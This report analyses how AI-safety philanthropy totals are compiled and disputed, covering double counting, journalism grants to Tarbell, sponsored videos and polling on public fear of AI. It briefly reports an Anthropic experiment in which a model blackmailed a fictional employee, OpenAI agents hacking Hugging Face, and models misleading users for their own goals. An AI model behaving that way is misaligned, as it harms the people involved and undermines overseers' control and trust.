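- $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy
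- $140,382 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps
- $100,000 for a bootcamp at UC Berkeley on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults
- $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for a laboratory called InterACT

These five grants come to $2,317,851. A full total is the same sum over many more entries.

Two public databases, OpenBook and a donations list by the researcher Vipul Naik, save some of the labour by gathering grants from many funders. They rely largely on what the funders publish, so a match between a database and a funder's page is weak confirmation, and anyone who merges the sources has to remove the duplicates. American tax filings help with charities that have no grants page, but they appear long after the money has moved and often describe a grant's purpose in a few words. As with Horizon, they may also list a donor-advised fund instead of the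 donor.

The mapper then decides which organisations belong. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish between AI as a tool that charities can use and AI as a set of problems that they can work on. Only spending on the problems belongs in a total for AI risk, but many organisations work on several problems. The Center for Humane Technology, for example, became known for criticising social media. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave it $500,000 for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. That grant clearly counts, but the rest of the Center's budget may have little to do with extinction.

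Funders' totals can also include money for causes other than AI. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million, of which about $29 million went to AI and the rest to biosecurity, longevity, fertility and other causes. Counting the whole sum as AI funding would overstate the amount that went to AI by nearly a fifth.

A map of grants also leaves out groups that have none, including one that has caused an AI company more immediate alarm than most organisations in the funded network have. Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, a Bay Area protest group, as an exception to the well-funded network. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, and its own X account called it very poor. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after reports that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened the company's employees.

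The third decision is which kinds of money to count. A total can include grants already paid, grants promised for later years, endowment money, political donations, investments, or pledges to give in the future. Even ordinary grants can be counted at different times. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A mapper who counts commitments can include all $68 million in the 2026 total, although Epoch will spend much of it later.

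### Weiss-Blatt's totals from 2023 to 2026

Weiss-Blatt built her first total, the December 2023 figure of half a billion dollars, from funders' websites, OpenBook and Naik's list. According to her Techdirt article, she counted money for "reducing risks from advanced AI such as existential risks" but not money for more immediate concerns such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

The rule is sensible for her purpose, but the funders' own labels make it hard to apply. For example, Open Philanthropy's list of grants on advanced AI includes one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for "AI Trends and Impacts Research", a title that could equally describe research on employment or on extinction.

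The total passed $1 billion when Weiss-Blatt added the Future of Life Institute. In an X post copied on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had both omitted the institute's $665 million. She wrote that including it brought them closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The exact sums are $1.165 billion and $1.548 billion, so she rounded down.

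This addition combined $500 million in grants that funders had awarded with the $665 million wealth of one organisation, much of which may still have been unspent. Fortune (2025) then reported that, according to Weiss-Blatt, the philanthropists had "collectively poured more than $1 billion" into studying or reducing existential risk. "Poured" is too strong for money that a charity has received but not yet spent.

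Her latest total, published on October 17, 2026, in *Nearly $3 Billion*, adds two funders that her 2023 article did not name. Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that, according to the EA Forum, works on conflict, the misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The last two columns of the table show her figures without $1 billion of projected spending by Coefficient Giving.

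| Funder | Weiss-Blatt's figure ($ million) | Share | Without $1 billion of projected 2026 money ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2,034.0 | 71% | 1,034.0 | 55% |
| Future of Life Institute network | 486.2 | 17% | 486.2 | 26% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 216.0 | 8% | 216.0 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 112.4 | 4% | 112.4 | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 30.0 | 1% | 30.0 | 2% |
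| Total | 2,878.6 | | 1,878.6 | |

Because the projection was for "over" $1 billion, removing it leaves slightly less than $1.88 billion. That is an undercount, since some of the projected money had been committed by October. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million to this work in August alone. Adding that back gives about $2.2 billion, and the true amount committed by mid-October probably lies between $2.2 billion and Weiss-Blatt's total.

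She had a good source for the projection, since Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. But its expectations had changed quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because it might put longer-term growth first. A mapper relying on the letter would have projected a much smaller sum.

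Weiss-Blatt also left $868.4 million out of her total. Including it would have raised the total to about $3.75 billion, so she did not publish the largest figure she could have.

The total grew by almost $2.4 billion between December 2023 and October 2026, but only part of that growth came from higher spending. The Future of Life Institute, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences account for $629 million of the growth, and projected money accounts for at least another $1 billion. Together, these make up about two-thirds of it. Additional grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed roughly the remaining $750 million. That figure is approximate because the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which she counted in 2023, are not listed in the new total.

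The figure for the Future of Life Institute also fell, from $665 million to $486.2 million, even though the new entry covers a "network". A running total of the same thing can't fall, so anyone who graphs the successive headline totals to show the movement's growth is comparing sums with different contents.

### Regranting and double counting

Suppose foundation A gives $10 million to B, a charity that makes grants of its own. B spends $2 million itself and passes $8 million to C, a research group. A mapper who adds B's reported income of $10 million to C's $8 million gets $18 million, although only $10 million of new money entered the network.

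The mapper can easily get the right total by counting money only where it enters, which gives A's $10 million, or only where it is finally spent, which gives B's $2 million plus C's $8 million. If the records mix the two, the mapper has to subtract every regrant from the sum. The error grows with each regrant. If C also passes on 80% of its money, another $6.4 million is recorded as income, and the uncorrected total rises to $24.4 million.

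A funding map that adds Coefficient Giving's grants to GiveWell's will count the same money twice whenever GiveWell pays out part of its commitment from Coefficient Giving. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced this commitment, which GiveWell will pass on to programmes that save and improve lives. GiveWell expects its own grants in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion.

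This overlap doesn't affect a total for AI, but it matters when critics count all effective altruism funding. Another hostile article in Pirate Wires puts the 2025 grants of six grantmakers aligned with the movement at $1.25 billion. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year and GiveWell committed $418 million, a combined total of more than $1.4 billion. The article's count must omit GiveWell, use a narrower figure for one of the two, or subtract some of the overlap.

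Similar chains exist within AI safety. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that began in 2026, gets its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and gives it out as new grants. A map that added the Future of Life Institute's wealth to the Center for Humane Technology's income would count even the Institute's small grant to the Center twice.

Weiss-Blatt's latest sum avoids the worst double counting because it lists funders and leaves out their grantees' income. It could still count money twice if one of the five funders had paid another, or if money had moved between members of the Future of Life Institute's network and she had counted it at each one. Her 2023 total was at greater risk of double counting because it included the Long-Term Future Fund, which regrants other donors' money. A correct total would have to exclude any grant from Open Philanthropy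 to that fund.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The largest published total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to its executive summary, a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. The pledges, which come largely from Anthropic's co-founders, make up 86% of the total. They are promises to give away shares of uncertain value, and the founders have mostly not yet chosen the recipients.

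The $5.9 billion is more comparable with Weiss-Blatt's total but still about twice as large, mostly because the Bull Moose Project counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. That is nearly all of the "over $4 billion" that the funder was reporting for all causes in February 2026, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and nonprofits. Excluding projected money, Weiss-Blatt attributes only about $1 billion to Coefficient Giving. Using her figure instead would cut the Bull Moose Project's total to about $3 billion.

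The group also counts more than $611 million in political giving, from funders including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, neither of whom appears in Weiss-Blatt's five lines. If the $611 million is part of the $5.9 billion, removing it as well would leave about $2.4 billion, close to a cautious reading of Weiss-Blatt's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the remainder could include many other grants unrelated to AI.

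A wide boundary can be legitimate, since someone who wants to know how much money the donors control should count all their causes. The problem is how the total is described. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Bull Moose Project president Aiden Buzzetti writes that groups "backed by Anthropic" have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

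Most of Coefficient Giving's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from Anthropic. Its grants include support for late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and for health programmes that the funder estimates have saved over 100,000 lives. InfluenceWatch, whose profiles conservative critics of philanthropy often use, wrote that recipients of the grants up to 2020 "tend to be politically non-partisan".

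The two documents also give the same percentage for different groups of donors. In the executive summary, 99.8% of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. In Buzzetti's press release, 99.8% is the share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees that went to Democrats. It is unlikely that both figures are correct.

The New York Post repeated the report's figures in an article that the technology blog Pixel Envy called "deceptive" in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post described the $611 million as donations to candidates, dark money groups (political organisations that need not name their donors) and AI safety organisations, which is a third description of the same sum. Pixel Envy compared the report's web of connections to a red string board, and added that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and has financial connections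 with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. Those ties are a reason to read the report carefully, but they are the same kind of evidence the report uses, and they don't make its addition wrong. Describing malaria grants as spending for Democrats is wrong regardless of who paid for the report.

### The funder's own figures

Coefficient Giving publishes enough to test these totals, although its figures also depend on where one draws the line. For 2025 alone it gives three possible answers to the question of how much it spent:

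| What the 2025 figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $157 million |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million |
| All causes | Over $1 billion |

Fieldbuilding means training people and helping new organisations get started. The same two AI categories totalled $46 million and $168 million in 2024. A writer could therefore accurately report either that the funder's AI spending had more than doubled in a year or that it had more than tripled.

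Another estimate allows a rough check on Weiss-Blatt's figures for the years before 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-compiled reference page, quotes an analysis on the rationalist forum LessWrong that found about $336 million of Open Philanthropy's first $2.8 billion went to AI safety. If that sum stops before 2024, adding the broader figures for 2024 and 2025 gives $855 million. Weiss-Blatt's line without the projection is about $1,034 million, roughly a fifth more.

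Different inclusion rules could explain a gap this small. For instance, Coefficient Giving's description of the $351 million does not mention policy work, and the LessWrong analysis may have used a narrower category than Weiss-Blatt did. The gap is wider if the $336 million already includes some grants from 2024. Either way, her figure for the largest funder is about the right size, while the Bull Moose Project's is not if it is read as money for AI.

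The funder's figures for 2026 are less consistent. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in early September that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year. According to The Next Web, about half of this was the $1 billion for GiveWell. But the AI team alone expected to commit more than $1 billion, and biosecurity had already received over $150 million. Those three items total more than $2 billion, without counting any funding for farm animals or housing.

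The $2 billion figure may have been out of date, or it may have covered payments while the AI team counted commitments. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year, which also suggests that $2 billion was too low.

The lifetime totals differ as well. Smith puts the organisation's lifetime giving at $7 billion, while the figure of "over $4 billion" was still in use in February. New grants can't plausibly explain a gap of almost $3 billion in seven months if grants for all of 2026 were to total $2 billion. The smaller figure may have been an outdated minimum, or it may have left out other donors. A critic who quotes either figure is quoting the funder correctly.

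### Research, policy and advocacy in one sum

Weiss-Blatt's total combines laboratory research, university posts, training, policy work and public campaigns. Whether they belong together depends on what the total is for.

Grants for different kinds of work can be added together when the question is about priorities. After her first total appeared, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. His calculation assumes that saving a life costs about $5,000, and it applies whether the money went to a mathematician or a publicist, since neither spent it on preventing malaria. A defender of the grants would have to show that they did more good than saving those lives would have.

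Sacks used her research for a different purpose, as evidence of "propaganda money". For that charge, a single total is misleading. Several of the largest grants that Coefficient Giving described in 2026 went to research and data:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend
- more than $70 million over two years, which its grantmakers recommended for the technical laboratory Redwood Research
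- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI
- $10 million towards an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

These come to at least $308 million, more than half of Weiss-Blatt's first total. Much of the money will go to computing power and salaries. At OpenAI's request, Redwood also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It is hard to call this work propaganda.

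Research and advocacy overlap, though. Researchers testify to legislatures, and a striking experiment can reach far more people than a paid advertisement. In her review of the documentary *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt criticizes the film for using an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee, and argues that the researchers had pressed the model hard to get that result. Anthropic did the research itself, so a total for philanthropic grants would not include its cost, even though few experiments have spread more alarm.

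Subtotals by type of work would serve readers better than a single total or one that tries to exclude research. In the five entries from Open Philanthropy's list, Timaeus received 67% of the money, and Training for Good, the only recipient with an obvious policy programme, received 20%. Someone making a funding map could sort the larger grants in the same way, with a mixed category for organisations that do several kinds of work. Readers could then see how much was counted as advocacy, though they might dispute the amount.

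Dollar totals are also a poor guide to which grants mattered most. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000, less than 0.01% of Weiss-Blatt's total, to the student project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several groups of about 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

### How much comes from one funder

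Coefficient Giving provides most of the money in Weiss-Blatt's latest total, 71% if projected commitments are included and about 55% if they are not. The funding would still be concentrated after any reasonable correction to the method.

Decisions about the funding are more concentrated than its sources. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about a fifth of the money given through Coefficient Giving in 2025, across all causes. These donors chose to follow its advice, so its staff influence more money than Moskovitz and Tuna supply.

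The staff can also act quickly. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. It encourages grantees to propose larger budgets, and it sees helping to create missing organisations as part of its job.

In his letter, Berger warned against thinking that a funder has all the answers and against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He also told Smith that infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Critics could quote both remarks, which are better evidence of the funder's power over the field than its share of total funding.

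That percentage may soon fall for reasons that have little to do with Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion across its causes in 2026, and one of its main areas is making society more resilient to AI. Weiss-Blatt's total leaves it out. Including its AI grants would make the field look less dependent on one funder, but it would also add an AI company's foundation to a map of people trying to restrain such companies.

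## Grants for journalism and publicity, and the claim that public fear was manufactured

When Sacks talks of "propaganda money", he claims both that donors paid for messages about the dangers of AI and that the messages made Americans distrust it. The payments are well documented. Safety funders support reporters in major newsrooms, individual stories, and videos by popular online creators. The effect on public opinion is much harder to establish, and most of the polling doesn't fit Sacks's account.

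### Tarbell's fellowships and grants

The best-known recipient is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of this and Tallinn 8%. Most of the rest came from the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker. Tarbell would have to shrink drastically without Coefficient Giving, so the claim of dependence is true of Tarbell, though not necessarily of the newsrooms it supports, most of which are far larger.

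Tarbell's main programme is a one-year fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine months, sometimes followed by a further year. Ordinary fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000 and senior fellows $115,000 to $135,000. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian, NBC News, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

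Tarbell also pays for individual stories. Its grants range from $1,000 to $20,000 and can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). The topics it sought that summer included accountability reporting on AI companies, government and military use of AI, effects on workers, and developments in China.

In October 2026 Tarbell began making much larger grants to whole newsrooms and programmes, and it plans to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first two were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a new show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR. A year earlier, Tarbell had planned only a $500,000 pilot for grants of this kind. A new show that starts with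 $480,000 from one source could come to depend on that money in a way that Bloomberg could not depend on a single fellow.

### Who controls the reporting

Tarbell pays the fellows, but the host newsroom's editors supervise them. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, confirmed this to Semafor. Crosson said that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, adds that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

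These rules cover interference in a story but not the choice of who gets to write one, which several critics have focused on. The education technologist Stephen Downes commented that Tarbell had already exercised its influence by selecting the fellows. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article, makes the same argument about story grants. Outside judges score the applications, but Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. An organisation that chooses which pitches to fund has editorial power before the stories are written.

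Tarbell answers that it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". This standard is less neutral than it sounds. In a 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its risks as a problem, and blamed it largely on their not engaging with the evidence. If Tarbell thinks people who understand AI tend to worry about it, choosing and training reporters for understanding will tend to produce worried reporters.

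In the appeal, Tarbell also said it hoped that reporters would treat AI with at least the urgency of climate change, and that those with expertise would recognise "warning shots", incidents that give early evidence of a serious danger. A recruitment notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Tarbell therefore does have a view about what the public needs to hear.

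Host newsrooms limit Tarbell's power to choose fellows, since they interview candidates before the final choice. They can also end an arrangement. Semafor had a Tarbell fellow for several weeks in 2025 and published none of the fellow's work.

### The NBC story and OpenAI's complaint

The most concrete dispute began in autumn 2025, when a Tarbell fellow reported for NBC News that OpenAI had used legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped to fund Tarbell. According to Tani, the company did not object to the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

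NBC should have included the disclosure from the start, because the fellow was writing about one of Tarbell's donors. But the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records only $150,000, which was for story grants to established journalists, not for the fellowship. Money for one programme can free up funds for another, but $150,000 is less than 1% of what Manifund's database lists for Tarbell. The grant's stated purpose gives critics a better argument than its size does. It was for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", a description that assumes the reporters will find harms.

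The newsrooms' replies were mostly anonymous. One media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell said of the complaint that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving and former executive editor of Time, said the funder has no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani thought that fellows had produced legitimate scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice about reporters whose salaries come from an organisation with a point of view. That caution seems right even if every story is accurate, because readers can't easily check which stories a newsroom would have covered with its own money.

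### The critics' count of stories and dollars

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its list of worrying stories covers chatbots and self-harm, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centres, and models that mislead users to pursue their own goals. Only the last is close to the fear of losing control of AI, while the rest are the present-day harms that critics such as Raji accused the safety funders of neglecting.

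The review also doesn't compare the fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets, which would be needed to show that the funding slanted coverage. Reporters on an AI beat write about AI regulation whoever pays them, and the newspaper itself pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers. The review's best evidence is about staffing. NBC took on its fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs, so Tarbell's money plausibly put an AI reporter in a newsroom that might not have paid for one.

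The Dossier's figure of more than $7,600 per article is harder to assess because the article doesn't show the calculation. An average of that size is believable for grants of $1,000 to $20,000. Applied to the roughly $400,000 that Abu-Fadel says Tarbell had committed over four years, it would mean about 53 stories, and Tarbell had listed more than 25 funded projects by September 2025. (The $400,000 may be too low, since Tarbell's appeal mentioned about that much for a single year.)

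The figure is a misleading measure of what journalists earn, because a grant may also pay for travel, documents and legal review, and an investigation can take months. The Dossier sets the number beside claims about coverage that resembles "a horror film", but grants have also paid for an MIT Technology Review project on AI and energy and a Le Monde article on how to test AI models for safety.

Neither article mentions a conflict of interest involving one of Tarbell's smaller donors, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluator Apollo Research. In 2025 he recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell and said the fellows who had interviewed him were better prepared and more accurate than most journalists who contact him. His praise is useful evidence because he can spot technical errors, but he was also helping to fund reporters who used him as a source. In September 2026 Tarbell returned that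 donation and others from the same fundraiser, $28,650 in all, because the platform that handled them had hired Caroline Ellison, a former associate of Bankman-Fried.

### Ties among the outlets covering the dispute

Several outlets that have reported on this argument have ties to one side of it.

| Outlet | Its part in the dispute | Recorded tie |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Published the story that OpenAI complained about | Hosted a Tarbell fellow |
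| Semafor | Reported the complaint and the $10 million fund | Briefly had a Tarbell fellow |
| Fortune | Reported Sacks's charge and the administration's campaign | Appears among Tarbell's partner newsrooms in 2026 |
| CBS News | Polled Americans on AI | Hosted a Tarbell fellow |
| Politico | Investigated Open Philanthropy and polled Americans on AI | Published a Tarbell-funded story with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
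| Transformer | Covers AI policy and politics | Is a Tarbell project |
| The Washington Post | Investigated payments to online creators | Has a content partnership with OpenAI |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Carried the Post's investigation | Received newsroom funding from OpenAI and Microsoft |

Transformer has the closest tie. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says its funders have no control over its journalism. Fortune's place on the 2026 list doesn't show that it had a tie when Roytburg's article appeared in November 2025, and her article covered Sacks's charge at length. Semafor disclosed its own fellow in the article about the other fellows.

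AI companies pay for journalism too. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Microsoft Put $10 Million Into Local News Fellowship* describes a programme to help local newspapers use AI. Abu-Fadel's (2026) *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* reports that OpenAI doubled its support in September 2026 with another $10 million. Half of the new money is credit for OpenAI's own products. The Philadelphia Inquirer nevertheless carried a long article about the case for fearing OpenAI's technology. Dismissing every outlet in the table would leave a reader with few to consult and would not show whether any particular story was wrong.

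### Paid videos and creators

Safety groups have more control over messages when they sponsor online creators. The Washington Post's reporting from April 2026, which ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, describes several arrangements:

- ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, paid for videos on established channels. One such YouTube collaboration reached 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow reached 1.8 million.
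- The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since opening a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. Its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month.
- The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and ended with an event in Berkeley. The fellows had to devote 60% of their output in that period to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe.

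A quota for subject matter goes further than anything in Tarbell's published rules. Creators can still choose their argument, and some talked about work. Green, whom ControlAI paid for a sponsored post, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

ControlAI had good reason to pay. The videos on its own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, and a single sponsored video drew about 200 times as many. But many of the same people watch SciShow every week, and the view count doesn't show how many became frightened and how many skipped the sponsored part.

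The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found in a study of public attitudes that people ranked existential risk lowest among the concerns it tested, below job losses and the effect of AI on human relationships. The low ranking is equally awkward for the foundation's cause and for Sacks's claim that public fear was manufactured.

### When did Americans begin to worry?

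Sacks argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. If he was right, distrust should have grown after the donors began paying for messages, and it should have grown most when they paid for the most messages.

Many Americans were uneasy about AI before most of the money arrived. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants that year. The figure had risen to 55% by January 2023, two months before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter.

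The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) put the "more concerned" share at 50%, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that increase came between December 2022 (38%) and August 2023 (52%).

Sacks could point to that jump, because it coincided with the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, both from organisations with safety funding. But it also coincided with the first months in which millions of people used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late November 2022. The poll can't separate these effects. ChatGPT may have drawn press attention to the letter and statement, which may in turn have made people more alarmed by ChatGPT.

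The next two years fit his account less well, because the "more concerned" share stayed at about half while safety funding grew quickly. Open Philanthropy alone more than doubled its spending on AI safety between 2024 and 2025. Little of that money paid for publicity, but the $1 billion that Sacks relied on includes the same kinds of grants. The Post described mass-market video as a change of strategy for a movement that had spent a decade trying to persuade elite institutions. Much of the campaign aimed at ordinary people therefore came after the rise in concern that it is supposed to have caused.

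Concern was high again in autumn 2026, though comparing those polls with Monmouth's is risky because the wording differs. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) tied Politico's 63% result to warnings from industry figures. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Altman and Amodei had spoken out. Safety donors may well have spent years bringing the idea of extinction to people like these, as a defender of Sacks might argue. But in that case the donors persuaded experts and executives, who then told the public what they believed, and "manufactured" is an odd word for public fear that arose that way.

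### Americans compared with people elsewhere

Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Roytburg reports that Sacks took the gap as proof that propaganda had reshaped the American debate.

The numbers match Ipsos surveys that Stanford University published in *The 2025 AI Index Report*. In the same data, Canada stood at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. American donors had no obvious reason to spend more on spreading fear in the Netherlands than in the United States. The gap between China and the United States was already 43 percentage points in an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, which found 78% in China and 35% in the United States. It grew by only one point as safety funding increased, and Americans became slightly more positive over the same period.

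China and the United States also differ in many ways that could matter here, including economic growth, trust in government and press freedom. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries allows a better comparison because it includes other rich democracies. Half of Italians and half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, although English-language campaigns are much less likely to reach Italians. In South Korea, the figure was 16%.

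A stronger test would compare similar Americans who did and didn't see the funded material. A campaign could show its advertisements in randomly chosen regions and poll people there and elsewhere before and after. Surveying only ControlAI's viewers wouldn't be enough, because people who click on a video about AI killing people may already have been worried.

### Which dangers people name

If a campaign about extinction works, people should name extinction among their fears. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people fear other things, such as cheating, bias and job loss. The Seismic Foundation's ranking supports his claim for the period before autumn 2026.

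The later polls are more mixed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, which is evidence against the claim that the public cares only about jobs. But the same poll found much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about this threat.

In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Concern about the speed of development crossed party lines. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters he could picture self-driving trucks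 running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night, a threat to his job that he could see without foundation-funded publicity.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. If the most radical safety groups were directing public opinion, more people would presumably want a halt.

These polls measure different things. A person who sees a "moderate risk" of extinction when a pollster mentions it may never otherwise think about it, and can still vote mainly on jobs. The high figures show that most people now accept extinction as a possibility, but people may distrust AI for other reasons.

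Some criticism of AI in the press comes from people who do not fear extinction. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism on neglected subjects, gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's effects on their communities. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), it accuses technology companies of pushing "extinction narratives". Its fellows' stories may well make readers distrust AI for reasons that Coefficient Giving did not help choose.

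### Experiments on alarming messages

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from differences between the people who choose to see it and those who don't. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured their concerns.

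The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. People were already worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and the headlines didn't reduce those worries, which remained considerably greater. So messages of the kind that safety groups pay for can increase fear of catastrophe, and the money could have had that effect.

The result also weakens a left-wing version of the charge, that talk of extinction makes the public forget present harms. It has less bearing on Venkatasubramanian's worry about Congress, which has limited time no matter how many dangers voters care about.

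Reading a few headlines in a survey is not much like following the news for several years. The effect might fade within days, competing messages might cancel it, or repetition might make it larger. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the 63% in Politico's poll, or the 73% in Quinnipiac's, came from funded campaigns.

Creators have also run informal tests. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from the company's research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The result shows how strongly online video rewards the most frightening accurate detail, whether or not a foundation is paying. It doesn't show what viewers believed afterwards, and because the video was already in circulation, some of the growth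 may have come from YouTube's recommendations.

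## Investments and personal ties between safety funders and AI companies

In a 2023 investigation, Politico pointed to several ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who comments on X as kevinnbass (2026), based a theory on one of them, a large holding of Anthropic shares.

### Which ties still exist

| Tie | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017 | Ended after three years |
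| Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | 2017 | Ended in 2021 |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | A nonprofit has held the shares since early 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | By 2023 | Ended in May 2024 |
| Jason Matheny's place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Engaged by 2017 | Continues |
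| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | Early 2025 | Began after he had left Open Philanthropy |

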